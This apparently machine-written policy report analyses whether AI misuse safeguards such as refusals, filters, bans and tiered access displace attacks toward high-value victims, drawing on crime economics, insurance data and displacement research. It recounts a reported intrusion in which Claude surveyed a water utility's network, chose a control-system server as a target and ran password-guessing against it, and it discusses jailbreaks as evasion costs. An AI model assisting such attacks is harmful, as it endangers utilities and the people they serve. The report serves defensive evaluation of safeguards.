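# Do AI misuse safeguards shift harm toward high-value targets?

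## What the question asks and which outcomes must be told apart

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to make its models harder to use for harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, check identities, and reserve some capabilities for vetted customers. Each of these increases the time, money and risk it takes for an attacker to get harmful help anyway.

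Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards, and over the next year the number of attacks using its model falls by half. Most of the attacks that stop were low-effort ones, such as bulk phishing of small shops. The people who broke into a hospital chain and a power company the year before have found a way around the new measures, and they hit similar victims as often as ever. The safeguard is a success if we count attacks, but it has not reduced hospital outages. Harm to high-value targets could even rise if some of those who used to rob small shops decide that, since every attack now takes more effort, they may as well target victims who can pay more.

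Criminologists call it displacement when making one option harder changes where, how, when, by whom or against whom harm occurs. The more worrying kind is retargeting, in which the same attackers turn to different and more valuable victims. Nobody appears to have measured retargeting directly for an AI safeguard. The available evidence consists mostly of analogies from burglary, terrorism and ransomware, and scattered observations of what AI users do.

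AI-assisted attacks on essential services do happen, though. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who got into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. The intruder had Claude survey the network. Claude identified a server that led towards the utility's industrial control systems, rated it a valuable target and ran a large automated password-guessing attack against it. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems. The case fits poorly with simple theories of displacement, because the intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and it was Claude that picked out the more dangerous target. A safeguard that cut off Claude's help might have prevented the attempt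 on the water system without discouraging the intruder at all.

### What each safeguard costs an attacker

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes measuring safeguards by attacker effort. Testers try to get past a safeguard, and the effort this takes is used in a model to estimate how much real misuse the safeguard would discourage. Different safeguards take different kinds of effort to get past.

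Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. An attacker spends time rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces until something works. Attackers can then reuse and share the wording that worked, so the effort per attack may fall quickly. Input and output filters are separate programs that screen the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. An attacker must find a request that gets past the filters and still produces a usable answer, which takes more attempts, and those attempts leave evidence.

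Account bans rely on that trail. A ban barely hinders an attacker if a new account takes two minutes and an email address, but it hinders them more if each account needs a fresh phone number and payment card. Identity checks add legal risk, since the attacker must either give a real name or buy or steal someone else's. Under tiered access, where the developer opens its most capable tools only to vetted organisations, the attacker has to pass for one, such as a hospital security team or a university laboratory, or break into the account of a real one.

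The extra effort that safeguards demand of an attacker mostly does not depend on the victim. Getting a model to write an intrusion script takes about the same effort for a corner shop as for a hospital chain, unless the developer screens some requests more strictly, such as questions about power-grid controls. But the attacker could gain far more from the hospital chain, which is why safeguards might shift harm toward high-value targets.

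### Why averages mislead

A small share of incidents causes most of the cost of cyber losses. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 insurance claims for incidents between 2020 and 2024. Companies with $2 billion or more in annual revenue filed 2 percent of the claims but accounted for 51 percent of the $4.8 billion total cost. Eight claims exceeded $100 million each, including one above $500 million, so those eight made up at least a quarter of the total.

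A second set of claims illustrates how a safeguard could halve the number of attacks but prevent little of the damage. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to late 2025. Half of the paid claims involved losses under $83,000, while the top 2.5 percent exceeded $5 million. The study gives the average only as a seven-figure sum, so it is at least $1 million. If a safeguard prevented the less costly half of these incidents and no others, total losses would fall by at most about 4 percent, because each prevented incident would have cost $83,000 or less. The average loss per remaining incident would nearly double, even though the largest losses had not changed.

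The same effect also works in reverse. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found a growing number of small losses in the public record, mostly from accidental data disclosures, and suggests that the spread of laws requiring firms to report even minor leaks may explain the growth. The added small losses lowered the geometric mean, which the institute had used to describe a typical incident, so it switched to the median. The mean can fall in this way even if serious incidents remain just as severe.

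How much the largest incidents contribute to total damage depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied events that struck several organisations at once and estimated that an event ten times larger is only five to seven times rarer. At that rate, the events in each tenfold size range cause roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much total damage as those in the range below. The paper measured size by a weighted count of victims, which tracks financial loss only loosely, and one of its largest events was an accidental one, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. The ratio may well be different for AI-assisted attacks. If it is similar, a safeguard that works only in the lower size ranges leaves most of the damage unprevented.

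### Five outcomes and the traces they leave

Tail harm is the harm from rare incidents whose severity exceeds a stated threshold. People who say that a safeguard "just displaces" attacks may mean any of several changes in tail harm, some of which are good.

An invented example shows how these outcomes differ. In the year before the safeguard, attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with the developer's model, and 20 of these are severe, meaning that each causes more than $10 million of harm. Attackers using other models, or no AI, carry out another 40 severe attacks. After the developer adds the safeguard, attacks with its model drop to 500.

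| Outcome | Severe attacks with the model | Severe share | Severe attacks by other routes | All severe attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 40 | 60 |
| Tail harm falls too | 10 of 500 | 2% | 40 | 50 |
| Composition effect | 20 of 500 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| Retargeting | 30 of 500 | 6% | 40 | 70 |
| Route substitution | 10 of 500 | 2% | 50 | 60 |
| Diffusion of benefits | 10 of 500 | 2% | 30 | 40 |

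If tail harm falls too, the safeguard stops severe attacks about as well as minor ones, and the mix of remaining attacks looks the same as before. A composition effect is a rise in the share of severe attacks that occurs only because minor ones have disappeared. The hospital chain in the opening example is a case of this, as it is no safer and no worse off.

Retargeting also raises the severe share, so it is easy to confuse with a composition effect. The difference is in the number of severe attacks, which rises under retargeting but stays flat under a composition effect. That number may also have risen because new attackers arrived or because the models became more useful to existing ones. Better evidence of retargeting would be a history of particular attackers, showing, for example, that a group identified by its code or payment wallets attacked dental practices before the safeguard and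 hospital chains after it.

The insurer Chubb reports that claims frequency among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue fell by about 68 percent from 2020 to 2025, while the cost of their claims rose by around 100 percent between 2024 and 2025. Criminals may have moved from small targets to large ones, but the figures fit two other explanations equally well: the cheap claims may have disappeared and left the expensive ones, or the same kinds of incident may have become more expensive to clean up. Chubb points to broader, more complex breaches and higher regulatory costs. A yearly count of claims above a fixed sum would do much to settle which explanation is right, and frequencies and averages are no substitute for it.

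Route substitution means that attackers keep their victims and change their tools. They may switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, or they may go back to working without AI. In the developer's own records, this outcome looks the same as success. The table shows 10 severe attacks out of 500 in both cases, so only data from outside the company can tell them apart. A safeguard that leads to route substitution can still prevent some harm. AI gives an attacker uplift, meaning an increase in an attack's chance of success, reach or damage. If the second-best tool gives less uplift, some attacks will fail that would otherwise have worked.

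Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement. It occurs when harm also decreases where the safeguard does not apply, perhaps because attackers overestimate what it covers or give up altogether. It would appear as a drop in severe attacks by other routes. But police raids and better-defended victims would produce the same drop, so attributing it to diffusion requires a comparison with attackers or places that the safeguard could not have influenced.

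Real data will rarely match only one row of the table. After the developer bans their accounts, one attacker might move to an open-weight model and pick a richer victim in the same week, while a less persistent attacker quits.

### What the attacker gains and what society loses

So far this report has used "severe" to mean expensive, without saying for whom. Attackers who switch targets choose new ones for their value to the attacker. Safeguards are meant to reduce harm to society, which can be very different from the attacker's gain.

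The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes American health insurance claims, caused losses far larger than the ransom. Researchers watching the attackers' cryptocurrency wallets put the ransom at $22 million, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack*. By July of that year, The Stack was reporting that the attack had cost the company alone $2.45 billion, over a hundred times as much. Change Healthcare handles 15 billion transactions a year (CBS News), so the outage also affected hospitals and practices across the country. In an American Hospital Association survey cited by Medical Economics (2024), 94 percent of hospitals reported financial harm, and nearly 60 percent put the effect on their revenue at $1 million a day or more.

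Ransomware attacks on hospitals can harm patients in ways that ransom figures don't measure. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare 163 US hospitals hit by 74 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 with unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the same state. Patient volume fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack, and patients already in the hospital when the attack began became more likely to die there. The abstract of the published version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), puts that increase in mortality at 34 to 38 percent. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, apparently without more deaths of their own. In November 2026, doctors in Guadeloupe had to postpone surgery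 and cancer treatment after a suspected ransomware attack (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

Plain theft works differently, because the thief's gain is roughly the victim's loss. Fortune (2025) reported that the theft of $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 made up about 40 percent of that year's total for such heists. It was worth more to the attacker than sixty Change Healthcare ransoms, but it didn't close any emergency rooms. A criminal who switched from extorting hospitals to robbing exchanges would be retargeting towards more valuable victims, and many people would consider that an improvement, leaving aside what the criminal does with the money.

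The two kinds of value may rise together within one industry. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* finds that US hospitals hit by ransomware were larger, more often profitable, and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care than those that were not. Given that pattern, attackers who chose hospitals for their ability to pay would also be choosing the ones whose failure hurts patients most. The two kinds of value also coincide for a saboteur who wants to cause a blackout, because the harm is the goal.

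Attackers can cause severe harm without choosing their victims carefully. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* recounts how the WannaCry program of 2017 spread by itself from computer to computer and infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, diverting ambulances and delaying cancer care. A victim's size is also an unreliable guide to the damage. Two of the eight claims above $100 million in the NetDiligence data came from firms with less than $700 million in revenue. A safeguard that stops only careless or unambitious attackers could therefore prevent an occasional catastrophe.

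### The order of judgement

Anyone judging a safeguard should first choose a measure of harm to society, such as deaths, hours of hospital outage or money lost by everyone affected, and set the threshold for a severe incident before seeing any results. They should then count severe incidents by every route, including other models and no AI at all, and compare the count with what would have happened without the safeguard. Models and attackers both improve from year to year, so a safeguard may have reduced severe attacks even if their number stays flat. The next step is to find out where the blocked attackers went and whom they attacked next. The total number of attacks and the average harm per attack should come last, as a description of what changed, because on their own they are consistent with almost every row of the table.

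## Predicting which attacks a safeguard stops and which it leaves

An attacker who wants money can use a simple test to decide whether a victim is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of success to the attacker, c the ordinary cost of an attempt, and s the evasion cost that a safeguard adds. The attacker goes ahead if

p × V > c + s

Rearranging gives the cut-off, the value at which an attack just breaks even:

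V = (c + s) / p

If a safeguard adds the same cost s to every attempt, and attempts succeed with probability p, the minimum value that makes a victim worth attacking rises by s/p. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each extra dollar of evasion cost raises this cut-off by ten dollars. Attackers lose interest in victims who were barely worth attacking, but victims far above the cut-off remain almost as attractive.

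The rule comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Strictly, c should therefore include what the attacker gives up, such as wages from an honest programming job. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley applies the same test to internet crime. He averages the gain over all attempts, including failed ones, and includes the costs of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. He thinks cost is the main limit on attackers, because if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone all the time.

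The same rule determines how strong a victim's defence must be. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks stop being profitable once the defence blocks more than 1 − c/V of them. If an attempt costs $500, a victim worth $10,000 has to block 95 percent of attempts to deter a profit-seeking attacker, and a victim worth $10 million has to block 99.995 percent. If a safeguard adds $2,000 to the cost of every attempt, the smaller victim needs to block only 75 percent, while the larger one still needs to block 99.975 percent.

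*Security Without Detection* (2025) estimates such a cut-off for a defence that makes repeated access to small networked devices expensive. Even under unfavourable cost assumptions, the defence should deter intruders who value the target at less than $10,000. That figure comes from a calculation, not from observing intruders. The estimate excludes state hackers, for whom another attempt costs almost nothing, and attackers who need only one attempt.

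### A worked example

A hypothetical market has 11,010 opportunities for attack. Each attempt costs $500 and has a 10 percent chance of success. Attackers make one attempt at each opportunity they expect to be profitable, and the harm to society equals the attacker's gain. A safeguard then adds $2,000 to the cost of each attempt.

| Value of each victim | Opportunities | Expected takings per attempt | Profit before | Profit after | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
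|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $500 | −$1,500 | $10m | $0 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,500 | $7,500 | $10m | $10m |
| $10 million | 10 | $1 million | $999,500 | $997,500 | $10m | $10m |

The safeguard raises the cut-off from $5,000 to $25,000, so nobody attacks the smallest victims any more. Attempts fall by 91 percent, to 1,010, but expected harm falls by only a third, from $30 million to $20 million. The largest victims still lose $10 million, and their share of the harm rises from a third to a half only because total harm falls.

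Assuming that harm equals the attacker's gain makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. If attacks on the largest victims in the example caused a hundred times as much harm as they earned, roughly as the Change Healthcare attack did, total expected harm without the safeguard would be $1.02 billion, and the safeguard would prevent about 1 percent of it.

Attackers, however, do not all have the same odds of success. A novice might have a 1 in 5,000 chance against a $10 million victim. That attempt brings in $2,000 on average, so it is worth making at a cost of $500 but not at $2,500. A flat added cost therefore protects valuable victims from people who would almost certainly fail. Ten thousand such attempts would cause $20 million of expected harm, so deterring them could matter more than deterring all the small attacks in the table. The safeguard removes attacks with a low p × V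 first, and these are the low-value attacks only if attackers have similar odds.

### How little retargeting would cancel the gain

Suppose some of the 10,000 deterred attackers try a $10 million victim instead. If they have the same 10 percent odds of success, each adds $1 million of expected harm, as much as 1,000 small attacks. Ten of them, or one in 1,000, would cancel the safeguard's $10 million saving. Total harm would return to $30 million, and harm to the largest victims would double. If their odds are only 1 percent, each adds $100,000, and one in 100 would have to switch to cancel the saving. The share of deterred attackers that must switch equals the expected harm of the attack they give up divided by the expected harm of the attack that replaces it.

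A shift of this size would be hard to detect. The largest victims in the example suffer about one successful attack a year before the safeguard and two after it, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. But the calculation may overstate the danger, because ten newcomers need to find ten more victims worth $10 million or attack the same ones again, and a company that has just paid a ransom may have less money and better defences.

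### Why would a blocked attacker move up?

An attacker who knew the odds and could attack either victim would have chosen the large one even before the safeguard. A 10 percent chance of taking $10 million gave an expected profit of $999,500, compared with $500 from a corner shop. The safeguard lowers both figures by $2,000, so the gap between them doesn't change.

An attacker blocked by a safeguard usually can't switch to a high-value target. Stigler (1974) notes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store. A safeguard does nothing to improve a petty criminal's chances at Fort Knox. Attackers would therefore switch only if they had a reason for passing up a profitable large attack and the safeguard changed that. The most likely reasons are limited time, sunk investment and learning.

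A safeguard that adds the same amount of time to every attack can shift attackers toward high-value targets. Suppose an attack on a shop takes one day and makes an average profit of $500, while an attack on a hospital chain takes 100 days and makes $40,000, or $400 a day. An attacker who can do only one attack at a time chooses shops. If a safeguard adds two days of work to every attack, a shop takes three days and makes $167 a day, while the hospital chain takes 102 days and makes $392 a day. The attacker switches to hospital chains, even though attacks on shops are still profitable.

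Economists call the underlying effect the Alchian–Allen theorem. Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, explain it with apples from Washington State. If a good apple costs 10 cents locally and a poor one 5 cents, a good apple costs as much as two poor ones. Shipping adds 5 cents to each, so in the East a good apple costs 15 cents and a poor one 10 cents. A good apple there costs only as much as one and a half poor ones, so people eat a higher proportion of good apples. An economist writing in the libertarian outlet Mises Wire applies the theorem to illegal drugs, arguing that the risk of enforcement adds a similar cost to both weak and strong cannabis and so favours the strong kind.

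The theorem is about proportions, so the East could still eat fewer good apples than it would without shipping costs. It is most reliable when the two goods are close substitutes. Shops and hospital chains often aren't close substitutes for an attacker, because attacking them requires different skills.

The switch to hospitals also depends on the safeguard delaying the attacker only once per attack. An intruder who needs the model's help on each of the 100 days may have to get past the safeguard every day. If each day's work on either target now takes three days, the attacker earns $167 a day from shops and $133 from the hospital chain, and has no reason to switch. Developers who worry about retargeting should therefore prefer measures that add more delay the more help a user gets, because a single check at sign-up delays a one-day fraud as much as a three-month intrusion.

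The risk of getting caught can also favour large attacks. Stigler points out that this risk adds up over repeated offences, so criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums. If each attack carries a 5 percent risk of an account ban, twenty small attacks carry a 64 percent risk of at least one ban, compared with 5 percent for one large attack. The advantage shrinks if the large attack involves more suspicious requests.

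An attacker who has already invested in one kind of attack might not switch to higher-value targets until a safeguard makes that investment worthless. For example, a criminal might earn $100,000 a year from an AI-based phishing kit. Attacking large companies would earn $150,000 a year but require $80,000 of new tools, leaving $70,000 in the first year. A criminal who looks only a year ahead would keep using the kit. If a safeguard makes the kit useless, attacking large companies becomes the best option left.

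There is evidence that attackers put off new investments. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, requires a large upfront investment. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) therefore predicted that mass attackers would mostly use simple flaws, exploit only one flaw per software version and be slow to take up new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported these predictions. In their model, though, attackers whose exploit stops working move on to the next available one and keep similar objectives. Sunk investment therefore explains why a blocked attacker might change methods, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker would move to richer victims.

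Attackers may also misjudge their chances against large victims until something forces them to consider such targets. According to Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, attackers cannot tell in advance which targets will be profitable, and they have to find many victims before they learn to recognise good ones. A fraudster blocked from bulk phishing might try a few mid-sized companies and find them easier than expected. Herley also warns that being rich does not make someone a viable target, since the world's richest people are easy to identify but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich. An attacker who loses access to an AI model also loses its help with finding targets, which Claude gave the intruder in Monterrey.

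### Scalable and targeted attacks

Whether an attacker needs valuable victims depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. In a scalable attack, such as bulk spam, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. In a targeted attack, such as a fraud that requires someone to study each victim, cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

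Mass attacks reach far more people than targeted attacks for the same money. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, the same $2,800 would pay for an attacker to spend an hour at the minimum wage on each of 386 people. In one experiment Herley cites, 72 percent of people fell for personalised phishing emails and 16 percent for generic ones. That makes personalised emails 4.5 times as effective, but the spam campaign reached nearly a million times as many people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes a similar point about passwords. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than they are worth.

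So the targeted attacker has to find victims with much more to take than average. This works better than attacking at random only if value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average.

A safeguard that charges for every attempt can turn a scalable attack into a targeted one. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley notes that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of victims has this effect, and he mentions proposals to fight spam by charging a little for each email. Attackers who continue despite the charge need richer victims, so this is one way a safeguard could shift harm toward high-value targets. Companies are probably more exposed to this shift than consumers, because anyone can look up a listed company's revenue, and cyber insurance losses fall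 heavily on a few large firms.

However, attackers also need better odds of success when each attempt costs more. Suppose that one potential victim in 10,000 would pay off, and that an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. Herley calculates that the attacker must find clues that are 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. If higher costs raise the requirement to one success in 10, the clues must be 1,000 times more common. The attacker then leaves many good targets alone and concentrates on the targets most likely to pay off, who may not be the richest.

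AI assistance pushes the other way, toward lower-value targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers used to choose between a careful attack on one valuable victim and a crude one on millions, and that language models let them tailor attacks to millions at once. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) uses a language model to carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish for about $0.70 per run, cheap enough to make small victims worth extorting. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that Herley's case against personalised attacks may no longer hold.

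In the choice rule, AI lowers c and a safeguard raises the total cost again. The safeguard should therefore first stop the attacks on small victims that AI had made barely profitable.

AI can also help attackers identify valuable victims. Carlini and colleagues gave language models half a million emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A model found over 600 passwords with more than 95 percent precision, while a conventional scanning tool found just over 300 with just under 70 percent precision. The most cost-efficient models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. A model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use. If a safeguard blocks this kind of analysis, intruders will find it harder to tell which victims deserve special attention, so retargeting should be less likely.

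### How the cost reaches the attacker

The safeguard in the example adds $2,000 to the cost of every attempt. Many safeguards work differently, and how a safeguard works can matter more than how much cost it adds. The table applies several types of safeguard to the same market.

| Safeguard | Attempts | Total expected harm | Harm to the largest victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,010 | $30m | $10m |
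| $2,000 per attempt | 1,010 | $20m | $10m |
| $2,000 per attempt, and one deterred attacker in 1,000 moves up | 1,020 | $30m | $20m |
| $2,000 once, reused for 100 attempts | 11,010 | $30m | $10m |
| Odds against the largest victims cut from 10% to 2% | 11,010 | $22m | $2m |

A safeguard adds a cost to every attempt if, for example, the developer reliably bans an account after each misuse and a replacement is expensive. Finding a jailbreak (a wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse) is more often a one-off cost. An attacker who spends $2,000 to find one and uses it 100 times pays $20 per attempt. The cut-off rises only from $5,000 to $5,200, and nobody in the example gives up. Someone planning a single small attack would have to pay the full $2,000 and would drop out. A one-off cost therefore favours attackers who work in bulk or whose single target is worth the expense.

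The developer can raise the cost per attempt by making jailbreaks expire sooner. In the example, attackers would lose money on the smallest victims only if the developer closed each jailbreak within three uses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a developer will eventually close every attack in a fixed, finite set, provided that each has a lasting chance of being discovered, repairs work and later updates don't undo them. If the set keeps growing, for instance because models accept ever longer inputs, the developer may eventually close each attack but always have others open. Their simulations show that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Faster repair would therefore hurt a bulk attacker, who needs the jailbreak to last, more than an attacker who needs it once.

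Some safeguards remove a capability that attackers need only for hard targets. An attacker may be able to defraud a shop without AI but need a strong model to get through a hospital chain's defences. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a successful attack on the largest victims from 10 to 2 percent, all ten attacks still go ahead, because a 2 percent chance at $10 million is worth $200,000. But tail harm falls by 80 percent, which saves $8 million, almost as much as the $10 million saved by the charge that stopped 91 percent of attempts. Uplift models such as the AI Security Institute's are meant to estimate this kind of change in the odds, which a count of attacks would not show.

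Losing AI help may especially reduce attackers' success against hard targets, because these have several layers of defence. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance of getting through n independent layers by raising the chance of getting through one to the power n. With a 63 percent chance at each of five layers, an attacker gets through all five about 10 percent of the time. If losing AI help cuts the chance at each layer to 46 percent, the overall chance falls to about 2 percent. Against a single layer, the same loss would reduce the attacker's chance of success by only about a quarter.

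That calculation assumes that an attacker who fails has to start again. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure and can reuse what got them through earlier layers. For them, the same loss of skill only raises the expected number of tries from about three to about six. The extra tries could still matter, since each gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, but they are a much smaller obstacle than a fivefold fall in the odds of success.

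### One penalty for small and large offences

Stigler objected to punishing small and large offences alike, because a criminal who already faces the maximum penalty for a small offence has no reason to avoid a larger one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he writes, the thief "had just as well take $5,000." Stigler calls the incentive to avoid the larger offence marginal deterrence, and concludes that expected penalties should rise with the expected gain from the offence.

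Account bans can have the same flaw. A developer that bans users for any misuse imposes the same penalty for phishing a corner shop as for probing a power grid. Someone who already expects a ban for the phishing risks no further account penalty by probing the grid. The flaw is worst where a developer has switched from warnings to bans for minor misuse, because the difference in penalties used to discourage the worse offence.

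But criminals also face penalties besides the developer's. Stigler notes that the state pursues serious criminals more tenaciously and that the owners of large properties pay for their own guards, so large victims are already harder and riskier to attack. A flat penalty from the developer leaves those differences in place. In money terms, it gives a criminal no new reason to prefer the large offence unless time is short or the risk of a ban builds up with each attack, as described earlier.

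A developer can make the penalty rise with the value of the target, for example by screening requests about power-grid controls more strictly or demanding proof of identity before helping with them. But to deter an attack on a $10 million victim in the example by cost alone, the safeguard would have to add nearly $1 million per attempt, and rewording prompts and buying new accounts will never cost that much. A serious risk of prison might deter the attacker, which is one reason to combine identity checks with reports to the police. Becker cites a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction affects offending more than the severity of the punishment. If that applies here, reliably detecting the most dangerous uses would deter them more than threatening harsher penalties.

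### When V is not money

Governments and ideological groups attack for reasons other than profit. Becker's model allows for these by counting an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic," so V can stand for whatever success is worth to the attacker. Outsiders can't easily estimate that value. Carlini and colleagues mention hackers who defaced the US Department of Justice's website in 1996 to read "Department of Injustice." A profit-seeking criminal would have had little use for that target. A saboteur values the harm itself, so adding the same cost to every attack would remove the saboteur's least harmful options first.

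A very large V makes almost any target worth the cost, but the attacker still has to be able to pay. Someone with $1,000 can't make an attempt that costs $2,500. A modest evasion cost might therefore stop a poor and isolated extremist while barely affecting an intelligence agency, which has money, trained staff and little fear of arrest at home.

Lower odds of success affect both, though a determined attacker can make up for them by trying again. If a safeguard cuts the chance of success from 10 percent to 2 percent per attempt, the attacker needs about five attempts to regain a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At $2,500 each, those attempts cost $12,500 and expose the attacker to detection five times. A cost per attempt and a loss of capability therefore reinforce each other against determined attackers, even though the cost alone would be useless.

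How much capability a state would lose is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states already had all the resources they could need and that the language models of the time were unlikely to help them much. Models have since become far more capable, so a state that lost access might now lose more. But a state is also better placed than a criminal gang to run its own model.

Someone with a grievance against a particular ministry or hospital is unlikely to switch victims after a ban, because the victim is the reason for the attack. Route substitution is more likely. A group that wants to cause as much harm as possible, and doesn't much care where, is more like the criminal who ran short of time. If every operation takes the same amount of extra work, the group may be able to do more harm with the same people by planning fewer, larger attacks.

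## What crime prevention studies show about displacement

The choice rule can identify attacks that stop being worthwhile, but it can't predict how many attackers will quit and how many will do something else. Criminologists have studied that question since at least the early 1970s, mostly for burglary, car theft and street crime. Their studies cover hundreds of cases in which offenders lost an option, so they are a sensible place to start when setting expectations for a new safeguard, even though they don't concern AI.

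The choice rule implies that when one crime becomes harder, some people will give up, because the next-best crime isn't worth the effort. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, points out that someone who occasionally shoplifts at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one when the local shop improves its security. Many people once assumed that displacement was inevitable, reasoning that if unemployment or a criminal subculture drives people to offend, blocking one crime only leads them to commit another.

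### How often researchers find displacement

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the belief that displacement is inevitable against 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Situational crime prevention changes the setting so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward, for example with locks, cameras or identity checks. Many of the evaluations checked several areas, offences or types of displacement, so together they contained 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of these and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

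Criminologists usually distinguish six types of displacement, according to what changes. The table gives the review's results for five of them, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports them (its total is 572). It also includes a hypothetical example of an attacker's response to an AI safeguard.

| What changes | Possible response to an AI safeguard | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
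|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Attack victims in another country | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Time | Wait until a new jailbreak circulates | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Target | Attack a different kind of victim | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Use another AI model, or none | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Offence | Switch from phishing to extortion | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Offender | A rival takes over the banned user's business | Not listed | – | – |

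The 26 percent is the share of observations in which two reviewers independently judged the evidence "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. It is not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere, because each observation counts equally no matter how many crimes moved.

Retargeting is a kind of target displacement, which appeared in 33 percent of the 80 observations where researchers looked for it. But target displacement includes any change of victim, such as when a burglar skips a house with a new lock and breaks into an identical one without it. The share in which offenders moved to more valuable victims must therefore be smaller. The rate for target displacement is higher than the 26 percent for displacement overall, but the difference may be due to chance, because 80 observations is a small number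 and some come from the same project.

Older reviews gave similar results. Three of the 33 studies that Eck reviewed in 1993 found substantial displacement. Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies found no displacement in 40 percent of them and at least some sign of it in the rest.

A newer review, described by the British security research centre CREST, found displacement more often than Guerette and Bowers did. It covers peer-reviewed studies up to March 2021, and 38 of the 69 that tried to measure displacement (55 percent) found some. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two reviews count. If a study checks for displacement five times and finds it once, the newer review counts the whole study as positive, while Guerette and Bowers count one positive observation out of five.

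The newer review also found diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it (91 percent), but this probably overstates how common diffusion is. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), an earlier review of policing studies, found that researchers were more likely to look for displacement than for diffusion. About half of the studies it covered had no result for diffusion, mainly because the researchers hadn't checked for it. Those who reported on diffusion may often have been the ones who had already noticed it in their data.

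### How much crime moves

Frequencies can't show whether a project did more good than harm. To assess this, evaluators can use the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It requires crime counts from before and after the project in three areas: the project area (R), a surrounding buffer area that displaced crime would probably reach (D), and a comparison area that the project could not have affected (C).

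WDQ = (D after / C after − D before / C before) ÷ (R after / C after − R before / C before)

Dividing by C removes the general trend in crime. The top of the fraction is then the change in the buffer area, and the bottom is the change in the project area.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives crime counts from a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the buffer area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area.

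- Top: 157/318 − 178/308 = −0.084
- Bottom: 110/318 − 207/308 = −0.326
- WDQ: −0.084 ÷ −0.326 = 0.26

(The guide itself prints 0.411, but its counts give 0.26.)

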